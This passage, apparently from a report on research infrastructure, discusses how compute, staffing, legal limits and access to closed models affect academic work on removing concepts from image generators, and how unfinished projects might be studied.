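Skill and hardware are hard to separate because one can partly replace the other. For example, a group that doesn't know about the speed-ups Khandelwal and colleagues tested might think it needs four times as many GPUs. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that running large clusters is a specialised job, whereas doctoral students often work alone or in small teams. This may help explain why so many of Gelles and colleagues' respondents would spend extra money on staff first.

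Shared work can reduce both problems. *EraseAnything* adapted older removal methods to Flux and published the code. *Differential Vector Erasure* then used that code to compare its own method with several others without repeating all that work. Prisma plays a similar role for image encoders.

Something similar happened in language research after Google released BERT, an early language model, in 2018. Besiroglu and colleagues report that the number of NeurIPS papers studying BERT or its close relatives rose from 20 in 2019 to 65 in 2021. Most academic groups couldn't have trained a large language model themselves, but the release let them study one.

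Shared artefacts let outsiders study only what someone chose to release. Without training checkpoints for Flux 1, for example, they can't find out when it learned to produce a certain kind of image. Remote-access services mostly host language models, so the gap for image generators is wider than you would expect from the progress in language research.

When a safety question requires internal access to a closed model, a researcher's employer matters more than their hardware. An outside group with 10,000 GPUs still couldn't read the activations of OpenAI's GPT Image 2, while an employee with permission might need only one machine.

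Legal limits apply to all research groups, rich or poor, though large institutions can more easily pay for lawyers and secure storage. With more GPUs, Creţu and colleagues could have trained a larger model, but they would still have needed a harmless proxy for illegal material.

Applying for help also takes time, and small groups have little to spare. Allen and Taufer mention a $293 million US government programme for AI in science whose first deadline came about six weeks after it opened. Universities with proposal-writing staff and existing partners can respond much faster than a lecturer with a full teaching load. Schemes that offer free compute can therefore end up helping groups that already have more support.

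### Projects that never became papers

Nearly all this evidence comes from finished research. The absence of projects that were never completed could make infrastructure look less important than it is. A student who wants to test removal on Flux but has only one small GPU may use Stable Diffusion 1.4 instead. The resulting paper will list modest hardware that was adequate for the experiment and won't mention the original plan.

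The popularity of Stable Diffusion 1.4 doesn't prove that this happens often. Researchers also choose it because earlier studies used it, which makes results easier to compare, so even a well-equipped group might choose it.

A survey by Gelles and colleagues provides some of the only direct evidence on abandoned projects. In it, 43% of respondents said they had never rejected a project for lack of compute in the previous two years, so more than half had done so at least occasionally. Respondents didn't report how important those projects were, or whether they went on to do something similar with a smaller model. They may also have blamed a lack of compute for rejecting projects that had other weaknesses.

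The survey left out anyone who had given up on research before 2022 or had never been able to start. Its academic respondents had all published in leading journals or conferences, so they had already obtained enough compute for at least one paper.

The UK's Gateway scheme could provide better evidence, because it chooses partly at random when it receives too many good applications. Someone could compare successful applicants with similar ones who were turned down, and record who ran the experiment they had planned, who switched to a smaller model and who gave up. If most of those turned down found GPUs elsewhere within a year, lack of hardware would seem to delay research more than prevent it. The comparison would still miss people who aren't eligible to apply, including independent researchers without an institutional partner.
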